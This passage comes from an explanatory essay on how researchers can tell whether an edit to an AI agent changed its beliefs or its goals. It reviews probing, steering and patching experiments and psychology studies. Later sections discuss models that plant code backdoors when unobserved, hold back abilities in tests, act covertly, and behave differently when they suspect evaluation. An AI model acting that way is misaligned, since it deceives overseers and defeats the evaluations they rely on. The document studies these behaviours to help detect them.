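The researcher should therefore ask about facts that were settled before the test and that the agent cannot affect. "Where is the red gem?" qualifies as long as the doors are shut. The question about the visitor mentions an action, but it is also safe because its answer does not depend on what the agent intends. Questions like the visitor one are needed to test the agent's beliefs about what actions cause, which are also part of its world model.

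Sometimes the answer to a question depends on the agent in a less obvious way. Whether the café will sell out of coffee today depends slightly on what the drinks agent orders. What AI systems usually order could depend on the agent much more, if many of those systems run on copies of the same edited model. In the backdoor case, whether the program will pass a security review next month depends partly on what the model plans to write, but whether the customer records in front of it are real does not.

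### Holding the evidence fixed

A language-model agent gets most of its evidence as text, and a single line can determine what it does. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, wrote prompts in which one field determined which of six actions was correct. A 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly 99.8 per cent of the time with the field in place, and 3.7 per cent of the time when only that field was removed. In another experiment, Jia replaced the field with one from a different case, and one model followed the wrong field 96 per cent of the time. That field contained a code for the action, so it was closer to an instruction than to evidence. Still, a line that appears in only one copy's prompt could easily have a larger effect than the edit.

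The researcher can keep the evidence the same in three steps:

1. Before the edit, save everything the agent can read: its instructions, the conversation, its notes and files, and the results of any tools it has used.
2. Give the edited copy and the unedited copy exactly the same saved text. If they use a tool, replay a recorded result, so that neither copy sees a later time or an updated web page.
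3. Ask each question in a separate branch of the saved conversation, so that the agent's answer to one question does not become evidence for the next.

As in the earlier tests, she should ask each question in several different ways and present any new evidence, such as the open doors, last.

These steps don't control what the agent writes for itself. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and every word they write becomes part of the input for the next word. The two copies start with the same text, but their inputs differ as soon as their reasoning does.

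Even a pure goal edit can lead to a false belief if the agent treats its own output as evidence. Suppose the agent that wants the blue gem writes that it will open the right door, and the researcher then asks where the red gem is. The agent may have seen many games in which players went for the red gem, so it may take its own sentence as a sign that red is on the right. If the sentence is 19 times as likely when red is on the right, the probability that red is there rises from 0.1 to 1.9/(1.9 + 0.9), or about 0.68. The agent now says that red is on the right, although nobody has told it anything about the gems, and the researcher may conclude that she edited its belief directly.

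She can avoid this by asking for an answer before the agent has written any reasoning, although she may then miss beliefs it reaches only by reasoning. She can also swap the two copies' reasoning, so that each continues from what the other wrote. If the edited copy still says that red is on the right after reading the unedited copy's reasoning, the edit probably changed the belief directly, not through the written reasoning. If each copy gives whichever answer fits the reasoning it has just read, the difference in their answers comes from the written reasoning.

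### Belief, value and action in a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a model's beliefs and values separately and compare them with its actions. They placed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a 9 × 9 grid written as text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step, the model saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. They recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

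The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by training probes that assigned a probability to each possible position of the model, to its having the key and to the door being open. They estimated its values from its actual moves, using inverse reinforcement learning. They then calculated what they call the belief-action gap, which is the expected value of the best move, given the probed beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

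In an invented example, the model's move has an expected value of 2.47 and the best move has 3.95, a gap of 1.48. If the model could find out its exact position before choosing, it could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than the best move gives without that information. The researchers count this loss from uncertainty about the grid separately from the gap.

Letting the model reason before it moved made its moves agree better with the estimated beliefs and values, reducing the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Judging by the probes, this was not because the model had a clearer picture of where it was. In situations that were not in its training data, the position probe identified the right square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 per cent afterwards.

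The values in this calculation come from the behaviour they are supposed to help explain. The fitting method also uses the model's true position, not the position the model believes it is in. If the model misreads the grid and walks into a wall, the method can only treat the move as noise or as a sign that the model prefers to stay where it is. A wrong assumption about the model's beliefs therefore leads to a wrong conclusion about its goal, as in the inverse reinforcement learning results discussed earlier.

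The inferred values also predicted behaviour rather poorly. With four moves to choose from, they predicted 29.2 per cent of new moves made before reasoning and 45.2 per cent of those made after it. The researchers fitted separate sets of values to the moves made before and after reasoning, so the two average gaps are measured against different standards. Okcu and colleagues say they recovered an inferred preference structure, not the model's true values. A researcher who used their method on an edited agent would still need a test like the two cups on the counter to find out whether its goal had changed.

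The researchers also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In 46 decisions, they interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it choose a move immediately, and asked six questions. Four were about whether there was a wall on each side, and the other two were about the key and the door. None of the answers depended on where the model meant to go.

The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. The model switched from one of the best moves to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them.

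The researchers also asked what would happen after a move, such as whether the model would hit a wall. While the model was reasoning, they asked these questions about whichever move it currently preferred. When its preferred move changed, the question changed too, so a different answer would not have shown a change of belief.

The 14 cases don't rule out a larger role for beliefs. A model can become less certain of an answer without getting it wrong, and none of the six questions was about which route was shorter. But across all the decisions the researchers followed, the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, even though nobody had edited it or given it new evidence. A researcher who sees an edited agent choose a different move should first check how often the unedited agent changes its preferred move when it thinks for longer.

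### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice. They combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move, and then made the model choose. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning.

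Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers' sentence said that, on another look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched if it had given the move it originally chose a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases. Even harmless differences in wording can therefore matter when a researcher compares two copies.

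The new move does not show whether the transplanted reasoning changed the model's beliefs about the grid, gave it a different goal, or just gave it a plan to follow. To find out, the researchers would have to ask the model about the walls after the transplant and offer it a direct choice of outcomes.

Changing the activations worked much less well. The researchers chose a window of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. A small network could read from the activations there how decided the model was. They added a steering direction associated with a particular move, and the model chose that move in 3.6 per cent of cases. A random direction of the same size did equally well. When they replaced all the activations in the window with those from another decision, the model made the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. (Large replacements can also put a network into a state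 that it would not normally reach.)

The steering result is weak evidence about how the model stores beliefs or goals. Okcu and colleagues tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, and they had no direction known to work in this model to check their method against. The model could also still read its earlier reasoning, which may have helped it return to its original choice. The random direction is still a useful control. If a steering vector meant to implant a belief changes an agent's behaviour no more often than random vectors do, the researcher has no reason to attribute the changes to the belief.

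### Reports, probes and a second task

Asking the model is the simplest way to measure a belief, and it can be very accurate. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about neighbouring walls in 15 grid positions, and compared its answers with predictions from probes on its activations when it made its decisions. The model's answers were all correct, while the probes were 73 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the direction.

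But a model may answer using information it did not use when it acted. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A single answer can also be unrepresentative. When asked whether the key was next to it in a given direction, the model was right 67.4 per cent of the time if the researchers took its single most likely response, and 97 per cent if they took the most common of ten sampled answers. And a model may answer falsely because it is going along with a claim or has something to gain.

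A probe does not require the model to answer honestly, but it can detect information that the model never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", propose stricter conditions. A simple function should be able to recover the relevant facts from the network's activations, and no equally simple function should be able to read them straight from the input. Researchers should also intervene to check that the network uses them. (These conditions cover the present state of the world, but not what actions would do to it.)

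The condition about the input matters in the grid study because the prompt specified whether the model had the key. Before the model began to reason, the probe for the key was right every time, but it may only have detected that information in the prompt. If two copies of the model are given the same text and the probe gives different results, the text cannot explain the difference.

The edit might still affect the probe without changing a belief. If the researcher adds a steering vector that points in nearly the same direction the probe measures, the probe's reading will change even if no later part of the network uses that information. A second reading from a later layer is therefore useful, because the network could have processed the change by then.

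A second task shows whether a belief can guide action. The researcher should set the success criterion herself and choose a task in which the edited goal gives the agent no reason to cheat. For example, she could ask the gem agent to label the doors for a museum catalogue. If the edit changed its belief, the agent would put the red gem's label on the right door. If the edit made it want blue, it would put that label on the left. Asking the agent to direct a rival to the blue gem would be a poor task, because an agent that wants blue might lie to keep the gem.

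An agent can fail the second task because it lacks the skill, or because the task doesn't use the fragment that holds the belief. It can also succeed without believing the claim, as the prompted models did in *Believe It or Not*. Those models mostly passed the ordinary truth probe too, and only pressure and stricter probes showed that they didn't believe the claim. Agreement between a report, a probe and a second task is therefore good evidence that an edit changed what the model takes to be true for the moment, but the researcher still has to challenge the claim to find out whether the model was only supposing it.

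A model's belief that it is being tested is particularly hard to measure. A model that hides backdoors and thinks the engineers are watching has a reason to say that it believes the customer is real, and to act that way in any second task they give it. A probe avoids that problem, but the engineers have to train it on examples of tests and real use, which differ in many other ways, such as length and tidiness, so it may detect those differences instead. To address this, they could give the same request to the edited and unedited copies and compare the probe's readings. They could then add realistic signs of a live customer one at a time and see whether the edited copy's reading and its code change together.

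## Experiments examined with both tests

The gem agents are invented, so we know what each edit did to them before any test begins. Researchers who study real people and networks don't know this in advance. In the experiments below, they changed something and then observed different choices. Some also ran part of test one, which checks whether the ranking of outcomes changed, or part of test two, which checks whether the account of the world changed.

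### Changed rewards and changed routes

In 2017, psychologists tested how people revise a first choice when something later in a sequence changes. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games in which they watched sequences of three images that ended in a reward. Suppose the images are rooms, and a red hall leads to a library and then to a vault with a reward of 10, while a blue hall leads to a kitchen and then to a cellar with a reward of 1. Anyone who knows this will prefer to start in the red hall.

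The psychologists then swapped either the rewards in the final rooms or the routes from the middle rooms to the final ones.

| | Before | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library leads to | vault | vault | cellar |
| Kitchen leads to | cellar | cellar | vault |
| Vault pays | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Cellar pays | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Better start | red hall | blue hall | blue hall |

After either change, the blue hall was the better place to start. But people saw the change only from the middle rooms onwards, so they had to work out what it meant for the halls. They then rated which hall they preferred, and the psychologists scored how far each rating had moved towards the hall that was now better. In a control condition, nothing changed.

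People adapted to both changes. Compared with the control condition, their ratings moved by about 1.3 standard deviations after the rewards changed and 1.2 after the routes changed. They adapted better to the new rewards, by a smaller but statistically significant 0.4 standard deviations. (These figures divide the reported *t* statistics, 10.14, 9.05 and 2.89, by the square root of 58.)

The psychologists' explanation is that people partly rely on stored forecasts of where each start will lead. Suppose someone has stored that the red hall leads to the vault and the blue hall to the cellar, and she multiplies a reward two steps away by 0.81. She values the red hall at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the blue hall at 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If she learns that the vault now pays 1 and the cellar 10, she can redo the sums with the new rewards, and the two values swap. But if she learns that the library now leads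 to the cellar, her stored forecast for the red hall still ends at the vault, so she keeps valuing the red hall at 8.1 until she has been through it again.

Such a store of forecasts is a successor representation. Someone who relied only on this would not adapt to new routes at all, while someone who worked out every route afresh would adapt equally well to both changes. The participants fell in between, so the psychologists modelled them as mixing the two methods. People also took longer to answer after the routes had changed, which fits the idea that they were working something out.

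A person who always works out the route could show the same difference if she learned about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. After seeing the swapped rewards once, that learner would expect 1.9 from the vault and 9.1 from the cellar, and would switch to the blue hall. After seeing the swapped routes once, it would still give the old routes a probability of 0.7. Ignoring the discount for distance, it would value the red hall at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and the blue hall at 3.7, so it would stay with red.

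The psychologists have some evidence against this explanation. Participants took about as long to learn the new routes as the new rewards. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms, and one condition changed only a reward, which made it worth taking a different exit from a middle room. This change makes stored forecasts out of date, as new routes do, but people have only a new reward to learn. Across the two experiments, people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

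When the rewards were swapped, the participants learned which room would now give them the larger reward, which they presumably wanted throughout. By the definitions used here, both changes were to beliefs rather than goals, and both came from evidence. Swapping the rewards is like a goal edit only because it changes what the final rooms are worth to the person and leaves the routes alone.

During the relearning phase, the psychologists repeatedly asked which middle room people preferred. The kitchen becomes better than the library after either change, so this question cannot separate the two cases. Offering the outcomes themselves, the vault and the cellar, would separate them, because only the swapped rewards make the cellar better. So would asking where the library leads. The psychologists needed neither question, since they had made the changes themselves, but an observer who saw only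 a switch to the blue hall could not tell which change had caused it.

The result also affects how to interpret an edit to a network. If the network relies on stored forecasts, an edit to its values could change its first action immediately, while an edit to its beliefs about a later step might leave that action unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the first action would then wrongly conclude that the belief edit had failed. She can test the belief edit by starting the agent further along the route.

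### A network with separate channels for belief and desire

In most networks, nobody knows how to separate beliefs from goals. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that keeps them in separate channels, so that a researcher can edit either one. The network predicts where simulated pedestrians are heading from their movements. Its channels hold estimates of the pedestrians' beliefs and desires, rather than its own.

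The pedestrians have 24 possible destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and, for each trip, a list of the places it believes are open. Every place is open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. On each trip, the pedestrian picks a category, chooses a place in it that it believes is open, and walks there by a fairly short route.

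A false belief and a change of taste can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian chooses among four cafés with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If it falsely believes that its favourite has closed, it chooses the other three with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It could have the same probabilities if it believed all four were open but had lost its taste for the favourite.

The network can learn to tell a pedestrian's beliefs from its preferences only because the simulator supplied the true beliefs, true preferences and destination for every trip in training. After training, the network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten of its other trips. To estimate the pedestrian's beliefs, the network compares those trips with five recent ones, because a pedestrian that has stopped visiting a favourite café may think the café has closed. A pedestrian that had grown tired of the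 café would leave the same record, but preferences never change in this simulation. Doering and colleagues do not claim that anyone could recover beliefs and preferences from behaviour alone.

The last part of the network predicts the destination from the estimated desires, the estimated beliefs and the path so far. To test the desire channel, the researchers replaced its contents with a pattern that favoured one category, either made by hand or averaged from the network's own estimates. To test the belief channel, they marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The table gives the average change in predicted probability, in percentage points, when the network had been given half the path.

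| Edit | Probability of | Pedestrians from training | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, hand-made pattern | the favoured category | +34.4 | +32.4 to +34.1 |
| Desire, averaged pattern | the favoured category | +14.5 to +15.7 | +13.5 |
| Belief, destination closed | that destination | −1.47 | −2.40 |
| Belief, destination closed | other places in its category | +0.61 | +0.55 |

(The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average.)

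The two edits differ in size and in how their effects are measured, so these figures do not show that desires matter 20 times as much as beliefs. The desire edit replaces all 24 numbers in its channel, and the table reports its effect on four destinations together. The belief edit changes at most four numbers, most of which already marked a place as open, and the main measure is its effect on a single destination.

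Even so, the belief edit has far too little effect. A simulated pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so a network that had learned this rule would have lowered the destination's probability to almost zero. The small drop is also less certain than it appears, because each group contains only 15 pedestrians and the researchers recorded many trips by each. When they averaged each pedestrian's results before testing for significance, the drop remained clear for new pedestrians (*p* = 0.0006) but was borderline for those from training (*p* = 0.052).

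The network is also poor at finding false beliefs. Its estimates of whether a pedestrian believes a place is open are right 76.1 per cent of the time. But in the eight patterns of belief that the simulator used, only 26 of the 192 entries mark a place as closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be right about 86 per cent of the time. Doering and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score for the places believed closed, which combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that are right with the share of the places believed closed that the network finds.

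The network's F1 score is 33.3 per cent. Doering and colleagues compare this with zero, the score for always answering "open". Always answering "closed" is a stronger baseline. It identifies every false belief, and about 13.5 per cent of its answers are correct, which gives an F1 of about 24 per cent. The network's score is not much higher than that.

The researchers suspected that the network did badly because false beliefs were rare, so they also trained it on pedestrians who had many more. On the test trips, F1 rose from 39 to 52 per cent. But about 30 per cent of the entries now marked a place as closed, and always answering "closed" would have given an F1 of about 46 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the easier test.

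Removing the belief channel changed the network's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, whereas removing the desire channel lowered it substantially. Since each pedestrian believes at most five places are closed, a network can usually predict the pedestrian's destination without knowing which ones. We could therefore learn almost nothing about beliefs from a network that predicts behaviour very well.

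Doering and colleagues also ran a stricter check. They made the same edit to the network and to the simulated pedestrian, then compared the network's prediction with where the pedestrian would then choose to go. The pedestrian's choice was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for five places picked at random from 24. With the usual small number of false beliefs, however, marking the original destination as closed did not reliably lower the probability the network gave it.

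This experiment illustrates the two tests unusually clearly, because the researchers can change a belief while holding the desires fixed, or change a desire while holding the beliefs fixed. But the channels can be called "belief" and "desire" only because the researchers trained them to match the simulator's labels for those states. A fall in the predicted probability that a pedestrian goes to a café would look the same whether the researchers had changed the pedestrian's belief about the café or lowered the pedestrian's liking for it. The persistence check could not separate these cases either, because the simulated pedestrians never revise a belief during a trip. A real pedestrian who had wrongly thought the café was closed would turn back after seeing its lights on.

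### A new target or misplaced cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the choice depended partly on where the cheese was.

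The researchers found 11 channels, about halfway through the network, whose activations were strongest near the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze, and recorded whether the network's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The difference suggests that the effect came mainly from the position of the cheese rather than from the disruption caused by replacing activations.

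They could also change a single activation, one of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value at a chosen square. The network then often went towards that square instead of the real cheese. The method worked better for some squares than others. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average probability of each correct move towards the chosen square was 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. At those rates, the network would follow a ten-move path without a wrong turn about 1.3 per cent of the time with the single-activation edit and 2.6 per cent with the 11-channel edit. Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well.

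Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations and describe the edit as retargeting the network, which implies that it gives the network a new place to reach. But they also explain the result by saying that the network behaves as if the cheese were at the chosen square. In that case, the network's goal would still be to reach the cheese, but it would have a false belief about where the cheese is.

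Their results give some support to the second reading. The network does not always go to real cheese, and it does not always go to the edited position either. In their examples, the network went to the edited position when the replaced activations put the cheese near the top-right corner, but not when they put it far from the corner. We would expect this if the edit changed where the cheese seemed to be and the rest of the network responded as usual. But a new target could also have to compete with the network's tendency to go to the corner, so the inconsistency doesn't show which reading is right.

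Another of their edits has the same ambiguity. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference in activations a "cheese vector". Over 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe this as weakening its pursuit of cheese, but they also report that the effect is often the same as if the network did not see the cheese at all. Even a hungry person won't go looking for cheese she doesn't know is there. Adding the vector did not change how often the network went for the cheese. We might expect it to strengthen the pursuit if the vector controlled how much the network wanted cheese, but it may have no effect if the vector only tells the network that cheese is present, which it has already seen.

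They made a vector for the top-right corner in a similar way, by comparing the maze with a version in which the corner the mouse could reach was higher up. Adding the vector made the network move the mouse further into the corner. The vector could have made the corner more attractive to the network, or made the maze seem to extend further than it does.

None of these experiments separates a new target from a false belief. The network outputs only moves, so nobody can ask it where the cheese is. A probe on the edited channels would not help either, because it would only read back the position the researcher wrote there.

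The persistence check also fails here. If the edit only gave the network a false belief about where the cheese is, the network should look elsewhere when it reaches the chosen square and finds none. But the researcher applies the edit again at every move, so the network cannot correct the belief even when the image shows an empty square. If she stops applying it, the edit no longer has any effect, because the network chooses each move from the current image alone. It will then return to its old behaviour whether the edit had changed its belief or its goal.

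A researcher could settle the question by training a similar network with rewards for reaching the cheese when the maze's walls are green and for staying away from it when they are red. She would then edit the channels that track the cheese so that they indicate a chosen square, and put the network in a maze with red walls. The network should avoid that square if the channels represent where the cheese is, and head for it if they represent where to go. This is a version of test two because the colour of the walls sets the success criterion.

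The result would apply only to the new network, because training on both tasks might teach a network to keep the position of the cheese separate from what to do about it. The original network's training did not encourage this separation, since going to the cheese always earned the reward. Its channels may therefore be like the bee's inner state, which both describes where the nectar is and directs her flight. If so, the edit changed both the network's description of where the cheese is and the direction of its movement, and there is no fact about whether it has a new target or a mistaken belief.

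### Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

With the hidden backdoors, much depended on whether the model believed it was being tested. In an experiment published in October 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to show this belief by writing type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, meaning ordinary use by real users. Type hints are harmless notes in Python code that mark what kind of data each variable holds. When the researchers steered the model's activations towards deployment, it wrote fewer type hints.

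The obvious explanation is that steering made the model believe it was no longer being tested, but the vector might also have changed the model's use of type hints directly. The contrasting prompts used to build such a vector might tell the model that it is talking to a real user in one case and an AI evaluator in the other, and this difference could affect its coding style as well as its belief about being tested.

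A second model with the opposite training would help tell these explanations apart. It would write type hints for real users and leave them out in evaluations.

| What steering towards deployment changes | Model that writes hints in tests | Model that writes hints in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that this is a test | fewer hints | more hints |
| The tendency to write hints | fewer hints | fewer hints |

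Researchers could also use a sign that has nothing to do with code. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) provide one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study.) They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models. In the documents, X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training made Qwen mention evaluation much less in its written reasoning but kept the section sign in its answers.

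Donnelly and colleagues also tried steering this model, and the most effective direction they found came from contrasting prompts in Hua and colleagues' work. Type hints and section signs have little in common except that training tied both to evaluation. If the same kind of vector affects both, it probably acts on something related to evaluation rather than on coding style. It could still act on something less than a belief, such as the thought of a test.

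Use of the section sign changes with the evidence, as it should if it reflects a belief. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign under three conditions.

| Prompts | No system prompt | Told it is an X100 model | Also told this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 7.7 | 14.8 | 62.1 |
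| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

A single statement that the conversation is an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent. But a model might add the sign without believing the statement, taking it instead as an instruction to act like an X100 model under evaluation. As we saw with claims in a prompt, correct reasoning from a claim does not show that the model believes it.

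The low rates are hard to interpret too. On AgentHarm, the model rarely used the sign even when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated. It may not have believed them, or it may have forgotten the rule about the sign while working on a task. The high rate on MMLU and the absence of the sign on HarmBench, when there was no system prompt, suggest that the model mostly reacts to questions that look like exam questions. The original Qwen model often remarked on such questions in its reasoning as well. So the sign is good evidence that the model has noticed an exam, but the model may omit it even when it doesn't think a conversation is real.

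Donnelly and colleagues looked for a way to read the belief without relying on the section sign. They tried ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about its activations. All of these came from the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The researchers applied them to activations from before the sign appeared and checked whether the readings predicted whether the model would use it. No method consistently did better than chance.

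*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found much the same in six open models. These earlier results seem to conflict with the result from Donnelly and colleagues, but they concern the kind of prompt the model received. A probe might detect the usual wording of a benchmark in the activations even if the model has drawn no conclusion about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the model had recognised one particular prompt as a test, which is closer to asking what it believed.

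The probes may have failed to detect it because they are inadequate, or because the further training changed how the model represents evaluation and probes from the original model no longer fit. The section sign may also be an unreliable label. Until a second measure agrees with it, a researcher who steers the model and sees fewer section signs cannot be sure she has changed a belief.

Another way to check is to ask the model, but Donnelly and colleagues point out that the question may prompt it to think about evaluation for the first time. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two versions of Claude after an interaction whether they had been in an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without being asked 11.0 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only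 2.3 per cent. Someone who counted only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised evaluations less often.

In the experiments on Llama, steering with features related to evaluation partly recovered abilities that the model had been holding back in tests. A changed belief about being tested might explain this, but a vector that made the model try harder would produce the same improvement. Hua and colleagues' type hints are better evidence on this point, because nobody would expect trying harder or behaving well to reduce them.

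We can reasonably conclude that steering changed something in these models related to evaluation. To show that it changed the belief, the researchers would need to find the belief's other effects. For example, a model that thinks it is helping a real user should expect someone to run the code, even though nobody trained it to connect the type hints with that expectation. The researchers would also need to check whether evidence that it was being tested could still change what the steered model expected.

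### Better conduct and more awareness of testing

The type hints were a harmless stand-in for behaviour that matters. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming. It looked for covert actions, in which a model hides or distorts information that people would want. After the training, the models took fewer covert actions in tests but showed more awareness of being tested. The training may have made them less willing to deceive, more likely to think they were being checked, or both.

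Schoen and colleagues tested the role of awareness by adding reasoning about evaluation to what the model had written, or removing it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed the rate of covert actions. So thoughts of being tested did affect behaviour, at least in these models. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite other work in which similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models had little or no effect on their answers.

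The obvious next step is to compare the model's behaviour before and after training in runs where it shows no sign of being aware of the test. An example with invented numbers shows how much we could learn from this. Suppose that, before training, a model mentions being tested in 20 per cent of runs. It acts covertly in 2 per cent of those runs and 12 per cent of the others, or 10 per cent overall. After training, it mentions being tested in 60 per cent of runs. If nothing else had changed, the overall rate of covert action would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 per cent.

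Now suppose that the rate after training is 2.4 per cent. The model still acts covertly in 2 per cent of the runs where it mentions a test, but its rate in the other runs has fallen from 12 per cent to 3 per cent. This looks like a real improvement in conduct, since it appears in runs with no mention of a test, and it supports the view that training changed the success criterion.

But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose that before training the model mentioned every test it recognised, but that after training it recognises a test in nine out of ten of the silent runs. If recognising a test lowers its rate of covert action to 2 per cent, whether or not it mentions the test, and the rate is otherwise still 12 per cent, then the rate in the silent runs will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 per cent. This is the rate in the example, even though the model's behaviour when it thinks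 nobody is testing it has not changed.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to know how often the model recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that current methods cannot reliably measure this, even in a model built for the purpose. The experiments with added and removed reasoning help because they change one possible cause directly. If researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same reasoning about whether they were being tested, and the trained model still took fewer covert actions, greater awareness in the written reasoning could not explain the difference, though an unwritten belief about being tested still could.

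The 500 clean programs in the backdoor case did not rule out the same explanation. Real training can also change a model's goals and beliefs together, so that it cares more about honesty and more often thinks it is being tested.

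## When an edit changes beliefs and goals together

A researcher wants to make the gem agent less sure that the red gem is on the left. Her edit does this, but it also makes the agent care less about the difference between red and blue. Tests one and two both detect a change, so she can't call the result just a belief edit or just a goal edit. She needs to know how much of the new behaviour came from each change, and whether the agent has a separate belief and goal to edit.

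### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes several variables at once. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on people's mental states are usually fat-handed. He relies on the interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second while everything off the path between them stays fixed. To show that negative thoughts cause anxiety, a psychologist would have to change someone's negative thoughts and nothing else that affects her anxiety. But a conversation that makes her thoughts less gloomy may also make her less lonely, which could itself reduce her anxiety.

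Eronen adds that psychologists can't reliably find out how fat-handed an intervention was, because they can't measure the person's other mental states well. They can also usually hold other factors fixed only on average across a group, which doesn't show what causes what in any one person. In a conference paper with the same title, Eronen (2018) said that researchers had no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. In the later article, Eronen says only that nobody knows how far such interventions support causal conclusions.

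*Making inferential leaps* (2022) cites a review by Chester and Lasko, who found that psychologists either did not validate most of their manipulations or measured only the state they meant to change. A researcher who tests a belief edit only by asking the model about the edited belief makes the same mistake, because she doesn't check whether the edit also changed the model's goal.

*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives total cholesterol as an example of an ambiguous variable. It combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which contributes to it. Two treatments could produce the same total but affect the heart differently, so "lower the total" does not describe a single intervention. "Make the model more helpful" may be equally ambiguous, because an edit could do it by improving the model's understanding of what users want or by making it care more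 about providing it.

Some of these obstacles are smaller for a network, because a researcher can compare the edited network with an unedited copy. She should still check the results for each kind of prompt separately, since an average can hide gains on some prompts and losses on others. The measurement problem remains, but she can estimate a limit on the size of the side effects she can't remove.

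The limit depends on how much data she collects. When the drinks agent handed over coffee 30 per cent of the time, 100 runs of each copy gave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference between them. She would need about 4,000 runs of each to reduce that to two points. A study that reports "no significant change" in the agent's ranking after a few dozen runs can therefore rule out only large changes.

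An edit might change only a belief at first, and the model might then write several paragraphs of reasoning that change its goals. A researcher can distinguish this delayed side effect from an edit that changes beliefs and goals at once by running both tests before the model writes anything and again afterwards.

### Dividing up a mixed edit

The gem agent's preference for the left door is the product of a belief factor, 2*p* − 1, and the difference in value between the gems. Before the edit, this is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Suppose the edit lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.7, lowers the red gem's value from 10 to 8, and raises the blue gem's value from 2 to 4. The belief factor falls to 0.4 and the value difference to 4, so the product falls to 1.6. With the same randomness (β = 0.5), the agent now opens the left door 69 per cent of the time instead of 96 per cent.

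Someone who saw only this fall could wrongly explain it by a belief factor of 0.2 with unchanged values, or by a value difference of 2 with an unchanged belief.

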